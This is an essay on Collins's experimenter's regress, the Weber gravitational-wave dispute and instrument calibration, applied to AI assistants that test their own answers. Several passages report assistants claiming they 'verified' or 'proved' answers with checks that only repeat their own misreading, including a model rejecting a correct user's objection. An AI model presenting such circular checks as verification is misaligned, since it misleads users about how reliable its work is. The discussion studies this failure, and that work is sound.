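# The Experimenter's Regress and the Calibration of the Tools AI Systems Use to Check Themselves

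## The circle between a result and the instrument that gives it

The experimenter's regress is a circle that can arise when scientists try out a new instrument. They trust a result because the instrument is good, and they call the instrument good because it gives that result. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, named the problem and set it out at length in his book *Changing Order* (1985). In the early 1970s he had interviewed physicists who disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in gravity that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Philosophers and historians of science have argued about the circle ever since, chiefly about whether scientists get out of it for good reasons.

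An AI system can get caught in the same circle. Assistants built on language models now answer a question and then, often without prompting, test the answer by writing and running a short program, searching the web, or asking a second model. A check is any such procedure whose result someone uses to accept or reject an answer. A person who is told that an answer passed a check has to decide how much weight to give that result. This depends on how the check behaves when the answer is wrong, which nobody has tested if the assistant wrote the check a few seconds earlier.

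### Collins's argument

The argument grew out of a comparison between two kinds of apparatus. Collins recalls in *My Eureka Moment* (2010) that, for his master's dissertation, he visited the half-dozen or so British laboratories that were trying to build a new and powerful carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. The builders had the published circuit diagram and bought their components by the manufacturers' part numbers, but many of their lasers still did not work. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser and picked up know-how that the papers left out. Collins could tell which lasers worked without a theory of what the result ought to be, because the infrared beam of a working laser "made concrete smoke".

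He meant to repeat the study on gravitational-wave detectors for his doctorate. In 1972, driving through Nevada to his last interviews, he realised that he could not, because the detectors had nothing that corresponded to the smoking concrete. A silent detector might mean that no waves strong enough to register were reaching the Earth, or it might mean that the apparatus was faulty. And if he had no way of telling which, he reasoned, neither did the physicists. Step by step:

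1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves exist, a physicist needs a working detector.
2. To find out whether a detector works, the physicist has to compare its output with what a working detector would show.
3. What a working detector would show depends on whether detectable gravitational waves exist.
4. That is the question the physicist built the detector to settle, so the argument is back at step 1.

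Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a critic's reply, reduces this to two definitions. The correct outcome is what a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. Zuppone (2018), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, turns the definitions into two premises about knowledge. We can know that a detector is good only by seeing it give the correct outcome, and we can know the correct outcome only by using a good detector. Zuppone also points out that Collins conflated two problems under one name, an endless chain in which each experiment needs another to validate it and the closed circle of the two premises. Despite the word "regress", the circle is more basic, because the chain would end if there were another way to know the correct outcome.

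Zuppone thinks such a route usually exists, because accepted theory can identify the correct outcome in advance, or at least narrow the range of acceptable ones. In those cases the second premise is false. Collins thinks that when experiments can't settle a controversy, social factors do, such as reputation, persuasion and who trusts whom. Much of their disagreement is over whether theory was firm enough to narrow the outcomes in a given case, such as the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves.

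According to Zuppone, the philosopher James Robert Brown attributed the difficulty of copying the laser to secrecy and rivalry among the developers of a military device, and doubted that it showed much about ordinary science. This objection may well weaken Collins's conclusion about know-how, but it has little effect on the circle, which depends only on the fact that competent people can build a device, believe it sound and be wrong, whatever the cause.

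### When the circle arises

Most measurement does not run into this problem. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* reproduces the numbered propositions of *Changing Order*. According to the fifth, apparatus works properly if it helps to produce the proper outcome, and "Other indicators cannot be found." This causes no trouble for the TEA laser, because everyone agrees on the proper outcome and can see it happen. The seventh covers the harder case, in which scientists cannot use a successful outcome as a criterion and disagree about who did the experiment competently.

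So the circle arises only when the instrument is new, people dispute what it should find, and the disputed reading is the only sign of success. A thermometer that a laboratory has used for twenty years has a track record. A brand-new thermometer has none, but nobody disputes what it should read in boiling water. The TEA laser was also new, but people could see that it worked because it burned concrete.

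The same instrument can also leave the circle as scientists come to agree. Collins (2016), writing after the scientific mainstream had accepted a gravitational-wave detection, expected that physicists would be able to judge later experiments by their outcomes, which they could not do in 1972. Collins has denied ever arguing that replication is impossible. His claim is about deep controversies at the limits of measurement, and according to Zuppone, he conceded in correspondence that theoretical arguments settle some disputes even there.

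### An assistant checks its own count

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for the number of working days from Monday 2 March to Friday 13 March 2026. The assistant answers 10. The user says it is 9. The assistant writes a script that counts every Monday to Friday date in that range, and gets 10 again. It then tells the user that it has verified the answer.

Both numbers are right. Each of the two weeks has five working days, so the total is 10 if 2 March is included and 9 if it isn't. An employee who takes leave from 2 to 13 March uses 10 days, but a supplier who takes an order on 2 March and delivers on 13 March has delivered on the ninth working day after the order. The question doesn't specify which count is meant, and running the script couldn't settle it, because the assistant had already chosen one when it wrote the script.

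People who work with dates professionally know that such choices matter. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024), which deals mainly with adding months and years to a date, describes software libraries that behave differently from one another and articles of law that follow different conventions. In British law, a three-month period "beginning with" a given day includes that day, so it ends one day before the date three calendar months later. *Time as Structure* (2026) presents a program that computes such legal deadlines after a person confirms the counting convention by hand, once for each statute.

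*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a set of questions that tests language models on dates and time zones, makes the opposite choice. To produce its answer key, the designers had to fix a rule for counting business days, which was to move to the next weekday and then add one fewer business day than the number wanted. If the next weekday after Monday 2 March is Tuesday the 3rd, then Friday the 13th is business day nine and the user is right by this key, though the assistant is right by the British "beginning with" rule.

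The assistant's script was new, the user disputed its number, and a printed 10 looks the same whether or not it is the number the user needs. Collins's circle arises under these conditions. A crash would be a clear sign of failure, like a laser that will not fire. In some computing tasks success is just as clear, as with a working laser, because a script meant to open a locked file either opens it or does not. But if a script runs to the end and prints a plausible number, we know only that it ran without crashing.

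If the odds before the run were 60 to 40 that the user wanted both end dates counted, they are still 60 to 40 afterwards. The script prints 10 whether or not the user wanted that, and a result that is equally likely under both possibilities cannot change the odds between them. The run did support the claim that ten weekdays lie between the two dates with both ends included, but nobody had questioned that. Zuppone's solution, background knowledge, helps only partly here. Two working weeks make about ten days, which rules out 14 but not 9 or 10.

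The user's objection was the best evidence in the exchange. It contained no argument, but a person who gets 9 has probably counted in some way that gives 9, and there is an obvious way to do so. Researchers who study how models respond to objections have had trouble accounting for this kind of evidence. SycEval, a test that *FIGS* (2026) describes and criticises, challenges a model's answer at four strengths, from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. It counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, the habit of giving way to please. *FIGS* objects that a model that gives way without new evidence and a model that corrects a real mistake after a valid challenge both raise the same total. In the working-days case, the assistant's check gave it no new evidence about the point at issue, although it seemed to give the assistant something to go on besides the user's insistence.

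*SWE-Journey* (2026), which tests coding assistants over long conversations, reports a very similar case. The model Hy3 had to write a conversion between two systems of astronomical coordinates. A simulated expert user told it that one angle was off by about twelve degrees across the grid. Hy3 answered that its convention was correct and that "I proved it", citing its own checks, which had been exact or nearly so. The user was right, and the error came from Hy3's coordinate convention. Hy3 had attributed it to a missing correction for the Earth's rotation, and its checks gave it a reason not to back down.

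### The answer, the tool and the statement of the task

When an assistant tests itself with a tool, a mistake can be in the answer, in the tool, or in the assistant's own statement of what the tool should test. In the working-days question, the assistant might miscount and answer 11, and a sound script that prints 10 would expose the error. Or it might answer 10 and write a script that wrongly treats Saturday 7 March as a working day. The script then prints 11, which also shows that something is wrong, though it takes more work to trace the error to the script. The mistake in the example was of the third kind. The assistant told its script to count both end dates, which the user had not asked for, and the answer and the script both gave 10. Mistakes in the answer or the tool tend to produce disagreement, but a mistake in the statement of the task usually produces agreement, which people take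 for success.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 14 models worked through 300 arithmetic problems with a code executor. The researchers secretly altered every number it printed, making it larger or smaller by a factor of up to two and sometimes flipping its sign. On average, the models gave the corrupted number as their own answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they could solve without any tool. So the models often abandoned a right answer because a faulty instrument contradicted it.

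Tools also go wrong by accident, and this can mislead researchers too. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared the tests that an AI agent writes for its own program with tests from a separate verifier. Their testing software ran every test without the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed on every program, even correct ones. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that they had first counted as invalid. They noticed it only after one of the agents under test objected.

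Faults in the statement of the task are harder to count, because nothing fails at the time. Sion and April explain that an agent forms a reading of its instructions and derives both the program and the tests from it, so if the reading is off, the tests "confirm the builder's misunderstanding". A shared error is a mistake that appears in both an answer and its check because both come from the same source. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 agent runs that ended in a wrong engineering program. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and its reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or an error. The model Kimi K3, for instance, misread a material parameter in a program about how metal hardens as it deforms. It used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, and its tests passed, but four of the five outside checks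 failed. Language models classified the cases, so the percentage is approximate, and it covers only failed runs.

Other work on coding agents suggests the same, though it does not isolate misreadings. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extend software stage by stage. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) calls programs that pass the agent's tests but fail the held-out ones "matched failures", and most of the failures it analyses were of this kind. Some come from a misreading and others from tests that left out a case.

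The instructions may also be at fault. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts test failures by where the fault lies, with separate labels for tests based on a misreading of the specification, ambiguous specifications, specifications that contradict the program's actual behaviour, and breakdowns in the test's own machinery. The working-days case falls mostly under ambiguity, because the user left a choice open and the assistant made it without saying so.

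### Calibration and the two error rates

Scientists ordinarily guard against a bad instrument by trying it where they already have the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new type of spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths. Before trusting it on an unfamiliar substance, a physicist can point it at hydrogen and see whether it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of spectral lines. Calibration is finding out how an instrument or a check behaves by applying it to known cases, which are cases whose right answers somebody established without help from the instrument or check under test. If no real example is available, an experimenter may feed the instrument a stand-in signal, an artificial input in place of the thing it should detect.

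Calibrated confidence is different from the calibration of an instrument. It concerns the probabilities that a person or a system states. A forecaster has calibrated confidence if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. An assistant could have perfectly calibrated confidence and still write untested scripts, and a thermometer can be well calibrated without stating any probabilities. The difference matters because an assistant that says it is 95% sure after running a check may sound as if it had calibrated the check.

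Calibrating a check that passes or rejects answers yields two numbers. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the check passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A single accuracy figure does not show the two rates separately. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents asked to judge whether a finished program was correct were right 53% of the time. If half the programs are correct, a judge that tosses a coin and a judge that approves everything are both right about half the time. The first has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of about 50%, while the second has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The difference matters to anyone who relies on approvals to keep bad programs out, because the first judge rejects about half of them and the second rejects none.

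In an invented example, the assistant answers 200 questions about dates and gets 160 right and 40 wrong. Ten of the wrong answers are slips in counting and 30 are misreadings of the question. The date script catches all ten slips but passes all 30 misreadings, because it repeats them. A bug also makes it reject four right answers. Its false-alarm rate is 4 out of 160, or 2.5%, and its miss rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Before the check, 20% of the answers were wrong. Of the 186 that pass, 30 are wrong, which is 16%. The check helps very little, although it catches every mistake of the kind its author had in mind.

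A miss rate therefore applies only to a particular check and a particular kind of error. Sion and April measured one by planting mistakes in a working program to see whether the tests would catch them. The agent's own tests caught 85.1% of the 46 planted faults on average, a miss rate of 14.9%. But the agent had understood its instructions in every run, so its tests contained no misreading that could hide a fault, and the figure doesn't show how they would do if they had. To measure that, the known cases have to include questions that the assistant is liable to misread. If every question in the trial had specified whether the first day counts, the date script would have had a miss rate of zero, but it would still have printed 10 for the user who meant 9.

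## Whether calibration broke the circle in the gravitational-wave dispute

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. By 1975 hardly any physicist believed him. Collins thinks the experiments alone did not force physicists to reject Weber's claim, while Franklin thinks they had good reasons to reject it. Collins and Franklin disagree most sharply about calibration. Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses into their detectors and recovered them from the data, but Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses.

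### Weber's bars

Bartusiak recounts in *Bars and Measures* (2000) that when Weber started, his fellow physicists expected that detecting a gravitational wave would take a century of experimental work. His detector was a solid aluminium cylinder 1.53 metres long that weighed 1.4 tons (Zuppone). A passing gravitational wave should stretch and squeeze such a bar very slightly. The bar rings naturally at about 1,660 cycles a second, so a wave with energy near that frequency would make it ring a little harder. Crystals attached to the bar turned the vibration into a voltage, which Weber recorded.

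The bar is never still, though, because heat keeps the metal vibrating, and traffic, earthquakes and electrical interference add to the noise. William Fairbank of Stanford, who was planning a detector of his own, says in an interview extract in Cardiff University's *Webquote* that cooling the bar was the only way to make it appreciably more sensitive. Weber relied on a second bar, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. He counted only the moments when both bars crossed a chosen threshold together, because traffic near the Maryland bar wouldn't shake the one in Illinois.

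Some disturbances will still coincide by chance. To estimate how many, one can shift one record by, say, thirty seconds and count the matches again. A gravitational wave crosses from Maryland to Illinois in a few thousandths of a second, so matches at a thirty-second delay must be accidental. The evidence for waves is the excess of matches at zero delay over the usual number at other delays. Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974), a critical letter by the IBM physicist Richard Garwin with a reply by Weber, reproduces one of Weber's plots, which covers 20.8 days with an estimated 414 accidental matches, or about 20 a day.

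In 1969 Weber reported about seven coincident pulses a day that he could attribute only to gravitational waves. A year later he added that over seven months the signals had peaked once a day, when his detector's most sensitive direction faced the centre of our galaxy. Zuppone quotes James Levine, Garwin's collaborator, who thought this claim probably persuaded many of the other experimenters to join the search. But the Earth hardly absorbs gravitational waves, so the signal should have peaked twice a day, once with the galactic centre overhead and once with it underfoot. The daily pattern later disappeared. According to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, Weber's detection rate was also about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity allowed.

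### Six null results and several mistakes

Franklin counts six other experiments that looked for Weber's waves and found nothing. The groups exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Weber disputed the count in his 1974 reply. He said that IBM's detector had a tenth of the mass of his smallest working one, and that its two versions seemed to be the least sensitive of nine installations. He also said that a group in Munich and Frascati had found a significant number of coincidences, although Zuppone lists the same group among the negative results. Peter Kafka, from Munich, and Schnupp made their apparatus as much like Weber's as they could, and their final report in 1978 was negative.

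The critics also found mistakes in Weber's data analysis. David Douglass, at the University of Rochester, discovered one in 1973. Weber's program divided the data into records of 1,000 slots of a tenth of a second each. If one bar crossed its threshold in the first or last slot of a record, the program matched that event with the next one from the other bar and counted a coincidence, no matter when the other event had happened. On a four-day tape from June 1973, Garwin writes, this error created nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences. Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that two other laboratories had made larger errors on the same tape, that the groups had needed 14 months to agree, and that the corrected tape still gave eight events a day.

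Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. The excess was 2.6 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in a hundred tries, and it appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which Weber's group attributed to known offsets in the Rochester clock. But one laboratory had recorded Greenwich time and the other Eastern Daylight Time, so the group had matched readings taken four hours apart. Weber answered that he had never claimed a positive result from this pair in a published paper, and that the excess grew after all known corrections.

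Garwin also suspected that Weber's group chose its thresholds after seeing the results. To show the effect this could have, Levine generated two streams of random numbers and cut them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most matches at zero delay. Chance should have given 1,811 matches, but he got 258 more, an excess of six standard deviations.

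The simulation proves that such a procedure can create a signal, but not that Weber followed it. He denied doing so, and in 1976 he and his collaborators published an analysis of the same data at many thresholds. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the lowest threshold and above 3 over much of the range. Franklin, who thinks Weber was wrong, reports that nobody in the physics community tried to answer this paper.

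### Two ways of analysing the data, and the calibration pulses

At any moment the ringing of a bar has a strength and a timing, which physicists call its amplitude and phase. An arrow can represent both, with its length showing the amplitude and its direction showing the phase. The arrow's tip has coordinates *x* and *y*. Heat makes the tip wander slowly, and a sudden pulse makes it jump.

Weber's nonlinear method compared the squared length of the arrow, *x*² + *y*², before and after. His critics preferred a linear method, which measured how far the tip had moved, (Δ*x*)² + (Δ*y*)². Suppose a pulse moves the tip from (3, 4) to (5, 0). The arrow is still 5 units long, so the nonlinear method registers nothing, while the linear method registers 2² + 4² = 20. If a pulse instead lengthens the arrow by 1, the nonlinear method registers 3 for an arrow that was 1 unit long and 11 for one that was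 5 units long. Its reading depends on how strongly the bar was already ringing, which is why Levine complained that it mixes the signal with the noise.

Weber preferred the nonlinear method because it gave him a larger excess of coincidences. He admitted that for long periods it gave an excess of more than four standard deviations while the linear method gave essentially none. He attributed the difference to single strong excitations, which could make the nonlinear output cross the threshold several times and so count as several coincidences. Levine objected that noise would multiply in the same way, leaving the signal no clearer. Weber also conceded that the linear method was better at finding short pulses, which most physicists expected. He concluded that the real waves must come in longer pulses than his critics supposed.

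To calibrate their bars, the critics gave them small artificial kicks of known energy and looked for these pulses in the output. They found the pulses with the linear method, but neither they nor Weber could find such pulses with Weber's nonlinear method. The critics also ran Weber's method on their own data, in case the choice of method explained their failure to see waves, and still found no waves.

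Although this looks like an ordinary calibration with a clear winner, the two sides were judging the methods by different standards. Weber judged them by which found the waves, and so assumed that the waves were there, while his critics judged them by which found the pulses, and so assumed that a gravitational wave affects a bar in the way that a pulse does.

### Collins on stand-in signals and on Garwin

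Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, questions the critics' assumption that a calibration pulse acts on a detector as a gravitational wave would. He draws a comparison with a voltmeter, which Boyd quotes in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021). Someone who calibrates a voltmeter with known voltages assumes that the unknown voltage will act on it in the same way. Collins thinks this hardly counts as an assumption, because "a voltage is a voltage is a voltage!" The corresponding assumption matters much more in a controversial field. The physicists had no standard gravitational wave to calibrate with, so they used pulses and had to judge whether a pulse resembled a wave closely enough.

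According to Collins, Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept that the pulses proved anything. He could also have rejected better substitutes for gravitational waves. His collaborator Sinsky had calibrated a bar using gravity itself, and Aplin and the Frascati group had built rotating dumb-bells for the same purpose. These devices disturb a bar through the changing gravitational pull of a nearby mass, and one could object that this pull is not a wave that has travelled across space.

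In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins asks why physicists stopped arguing around 1975, given that a poor detector could account for each null result. His answer centers on Garwin, who was the first to publish a flat denial, after which others seemed to follow. Collins also credits Garwin with persuading another physicist to make Weber's programming error public. After that, according to Collins, the circle no longer troubled physicists because they agreed on what a good instrument would show, and they took a positive result as a sign of a faulty detector.

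None of this makes the critics irrational, and Collins has said he never argued that they were. In his account of the case, he gives many scientific reasons for doubting Weber. He also thinks someone could have gone through the evidence, noted the flaw in each piece, and declined to reject Weber's claim outright.

### How much a stand-in can prove

When an instrument or a check passes a test on a substitute for the real thing, the result shows only that it responds to the substitute. To conclude that it would also respond to the real thing, we have to assume that the two are alike in every respect that affects the instrument, and the test gives no evidence of that. The same problem applies to tests that plant errors in AI answers, because planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors a system makes by itself.

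A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how doubt about the calibration pulses limits the weight of null results. Suppose a detector catches 95% of its calibration pulses. A physicist is 90% sure that real waves act like the pulses, and thinks the detector would miss them completely if they don't. If Weber's waves exist, the chance of a null result is the 10% chance that they don't act like the pulses, plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5%. If there are no waves, a null result is nearly certain. One null result therefore lowers the odds that the waves exist by a factor of about seven. Six null results from detectors calibrated with the same kind of pulse lower the odds by a factor of about ten in total, and a hundred would lower them by about the same factor, because the doubt about the pulses applies to all the detectors at once.

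Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on the pulses, so it escapes this limit. Kafka and Schnupp built a near copy of Weber's apparatus and used a close approximation to his analysis. If his set-up could detect waves, theirs should have detected them too, whatever the waves were like. Collins can reply that a near copy may lack the skill that made the original work. Weber made a similar argument in one of the interview extracts from Cardiff University. He said in 1975 that he couldn't recall a complex experiment that worked well when first switched on, and that people were unlikely to take the trouble needed to confirm his results.

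The data taken four hours apart and Levine's random numbers are a different kind of test, because the right answer is known to be that no wave hit both bars. A method that finds a large excess in them gives false alarms, whether or not real waves resemble a calibration pulse. Collins's objection is that an instrument that detects every calibration pulse may still miss real waves, which does not explain false alarms. But the random numbers test a procedure that Weber denied using, and the four-hour excess was small enough to be due to chance, so neither settles the dispute.

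### Franklin's reply and Collins's answer

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with the philosopher Slobodan Perović, Franklin answers Collins that the physicists weighed several pieces of evidence and reached a reasoned judgement. The six groups had checked one another's work, searched for the longer pulses that Weber suggested, and calibrated their detectors. The programming error, the four-hour mistake and the suspicion of selective thresholds counted against Weber, and it was doubtful whether his apparatus could have produced such narrow coincidences. Levine had simulated Weber's electronics and found that they would have spread a real pulse over several tenth-of-a-second slots, whereas Weber's excess fell in one. There is no rule for how many such faults are enough to reject a claim, but Franklin still thinks the judgement was reasonable.

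He also thinks Collins chose an unusual case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the stand-in signal is plainly adequate in most experiments, and where it is doubtful, physicists go to considerable trouble to establish that it will do. In the Weber dispute, for example, Weber had suggested that a bar might hold stored energy that a gravitational wave could release, making the bar respond far more strongly than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues in Glasgow tested this in two ways in 1973. They injected pulses too weak to register, and over two months none became detectable. They then sent in trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that the early ones would use up any stored energy and come out larger than the later ones. All five came out about the same size.

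This is a good answer to a critic who specifies how the real thing might differ from the stand-in, because the experimenter can then build that difference into the test. It does not work against a critic who says only that there may be some difference. But that objection applies to every calibration, including a voltmeter's, so anyone who accepts voltmeters needs a reason to raise it here.

Collins replied to Franklin in the same journal in 1994, in a paper whose title called the episode a strong confirmation of the regress. He argues that good reasons are not always enough. In a short text that he and Franklin published together in 2016, and that Boyd quotes, Collins accepts that scientists need criteria like those Franklin lists to establish a new phenomenon, but denies that the criteria are enough "where dispute runs deep".

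Collins is right that Weber had an answer to each point, but Weber needed all of the answers to be true. The pulses had to be a poor stand-in, the June tape had to be unrepresentative, the Rochester excess had to be luck or something real that survived the correction, and the group in Munich had to have copied his apparatus badly. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. That leaves out the original objection, that Weber saw a thousand times too many waves.

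Franklin's case does not cover everything that happened, however. By his own account, physicists had stopped paying attention when Weber published his 1976 defence, and Collins remarks that the papers "might just as well not have been written". Franklin could think of only one way to check Weber's new claim, having another physicist reanalyse Weber's data, and he reports no such reanalysis. The evidence available by 1975 justified disbelieving Weber, but the decision to stop listening to him went somewhat further and, as Collins says, reputation played a part in it.

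### Later attempts to cut the circle

Other philosophers and historians have asked whether the circle was ever special to experiments. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, argue that Collins repeated an ancient debate about scepticism. Zuppone recalls the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus's argument that people can't establish a standard of truth without first agreeing on another standard to judge it by, and so on without end. Godin and Gingras recommend the solution of the mitigated sceptics, who gave up certainty and accepted beliefs with enough in their favour. Collins answered that his forerunners wrote before anyone had thought of controlled experiments. But if the argument is as general as Godin and Gingras say, it gives no particular reason to distrust physicists, since it would apply just as well to the sociologist who studies them.

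The philosopher Uljana Feest, like Zuppone, separates the circle from the regress. In her 2016 paper, the regress starts when scientists try to justify their judgements about a device or result and find that these rest partly on skills nobody can fully put into words. Feest thinks scientists can make progress by stating their unspoken assumptions so that others can criticise them. The clocks in Maryland and Rochester are a simple example, since nobody had stated which time zone each laboratory used.

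Boyd follows Feest in separating the circle from the regress, and argues that calibration breaks the circle but leaves the regress. A leak detector for vacuum equipment is an example. It senses helium, so an operator can attach a canister that leaks helium at a known rate and adjust the scale until the reading is right. But somebody must have measured the canister's leak with an instrument calibrated against something else, and so on. Boyd answers that scientists stop the regress by provisionally adopting assumptions, which they use and then revise if results turn out badly, as happened in the history of the thermometer.

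Boyd grants that calibration on the model of the leak detector cannot break the circle by itself in exotic cases, because a detector may respond differently to a stand-in than to something nobody has measured before. But she adds that Weber's detector had already failed to show that it was fit for the task before this possible difference mattered.

Perović raised a different difficulty for Franklin, who had defended calibration on the ground that it does not depend on the outcome of the experiment. Perović found that calibration and outcome do depend on each other in measurements of the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle, at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. To measure the mass, physicists have to recognise the sprays of particles that come from bottom quarks. They get better at this by studying events that contain top quarks, and to do so they rely on what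 they already know about the top quark's mass. Perović thinks that the process escapes Collins's problem because the result of one round of measurement is used to calibrate the next round and never its own, which would be circular.

Boyd replies that this process needed a starting point. The first calibrations at Geneva used the mass that physicists had measured at the Tevatron, an older American accelerator. She therefore takes the case as support for Franklin. It gives only limited support in the Weber dispute, because no earlier machine had measured a gravitational wave, so neither Weber nor his critics had a trusted value to start from. Perović also explains the agreement at Geneva by the physicists' shared acceptance of the background theories. Physicists in the 1970s shared general relativity too, and it implied that Weber's rate was far too high, but Weber could answer that the bars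 might respond more strongly than the usual calculation assumed.

### How physicists calibrate detectors today

Physicists first detected a gravitational wave directly on 14 September 2015, using LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana. Each detector splits a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and measures tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. Physicists already had indirect evidence that the waves exist. Zuppone mentions a pair of stars, PSR 1913+16, whose orbit changes as expected if they give off gravitational waves.

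LIGO's staff calibrate a detector by shining a second laser on a mirror at the end of an arm. The light pushes slightly on the mirror as it reflects. When the beam's power varies by *P* at frequency *f*, a mirror of mass *M* moves back and forth by 2*P* / (*Mc*(2π*f*)²), where *c* is the speed of light. For a 40-kilogram mirror and a variation of one watt at 100 cycles a second, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a quarter of the width of a proton. The staff compare this movement with the detector's reading. To know how far the mirror moved, they need to trust a power meter and some well-established mechanics, but they don't need to assume anything about gravitational waves.

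They also inject whole signals. Actuators move the mirrors in the pattern that two merging black holes should produce, and the analysts check whether their programs recover it. On a few occasions a small group did this secretly. In September 2010 the collaboration found what looked like a merger, spent months analysing it and drafted a paper. When its members opened a sealed envelope in March 2011, they learned that the signal was an injection. Collins, who had by then followed the field for decades, describes an earlier secret injection in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011). Weber had reported in 1977 that his own group sometimes inserted false signals into the data and detected them. LIGO's secret injections were a more thorough test because the analysts did not know which signals were false, so the injections also tested their judgement about what to accept.

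A secret injection is still a stand-in for a real wave. The designers calculated its shape from general relativity, so it measures how well the team finds waves of the kind that the theory describes. If real waves had been quite different, the team could have recovered every injection and missed all the real ones. Collins's objection applies here as it did to the pulses of the 1970s, although physicists in 2010 had much better grounds for expecting the theory to be right.

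On 17 August 2017 LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, recorded a wave from the merger of two neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars. About 1.7 seconds after the merger, the Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays. Fermi detects roughly 240 such bursts a year, so the chance that one falls within two seconds of a given moment is about 1 in 30,000. Astronomers then found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away, in the part of the sky the wave had come from. The distance they estimated from the strength of the wave agreed with the galaxy's distance, within a fairly wide margin of error.

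The satellite that detected the gamma-ray burst did not depend on the calibration of LIGO's mirrors. The burst was therefore a sign of success from outside the circle, the kind of sign Collins had found for the laser but not for the bars. It also gave some support to using light pressure as a stand-in for a gravitational wave, because a detector calibrated that way had given a sensible distance for a real wave. Zuppone points out that if Weber's signals had been real, astronomers should have observed other effects along with them, and they observed none.

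This counts against the view that new instruments can never escape the circle, which Collins does not hold. His claim was about the years when nobody had such a sign, and an event in 2017 cannot show that the physicists of 1975 had one. Those physicists could argue that their calibration pulses resembled a gravitational wave, but they could not demonstrate it. Their case against Weber was sound mainly because much of it, including the clocks and the near copy of his detector in Munich, did not depend on the pulses.

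## Tracing what a check rests on

The physicists who argued about Weber's bars could say what each piece of evidence depended on. Someone who reads that an AI assistant has verified its answer seldom knows that much about the check. Three questions bring out most of it:

1. Who stated what the check should test?
2. What produces the verdict?
3. Could the verdict have gone against the answer, and for what kinds of mistake?

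The assistant defined the test in the script that counted working days, and Python produced the result. That result could have revealed a counting mistake, but not a misreading of the question.

Even when a verdict is right, it matters whether it could have gone the other way. Philosophers have debated why since 2000, mostly using the example of a car's fuel gauge.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

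The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. A driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no reason to think it is reliable. On the first day the gauge reads full, so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. In the version that Barnett (2013) uses in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, she does this for ten days without ever checking the tank with a dipstick, then concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

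Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne has plainly learned nothing about her gauge, yet by that theory she does nothing wrong, because her gauge and eyesight are reliable and the rest is simple logic. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, because such theories make knowledge too easy to get.

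*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) examines one of Cohen's own examples, set in a furniture shop. Cohen's son wants a red table, and worries that the one in front of them may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems to follow, but the argument relies on how the table looks, which is what the son was unsure he could trust. The assistant that answered the user's objection by rerunning its own count was reasoning in much the same way.

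In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum uses an old idea to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator doesn't yet have justification for believing a claim, knows in advance that she won't end up with justification for rejecting it, and knows in advance that she will end up with justification for believing it if it is true. Titelbaum thinks that no correct theory of justification allows such an investigation, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

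His example is a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he has not. The king therefore knows before the evening starts that he will hear convincing stories. The stories he hears are all true, but it would still be absurd for him to believe the rumour because of them, since his order guaranteed convincing stories whether or not the rumour was true.

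The same point holds for probabilities. Before running a check, our confidence that an answer is right has to equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(right) = P(pass) × P(right | pass) + P(fail) × P(right | fail)

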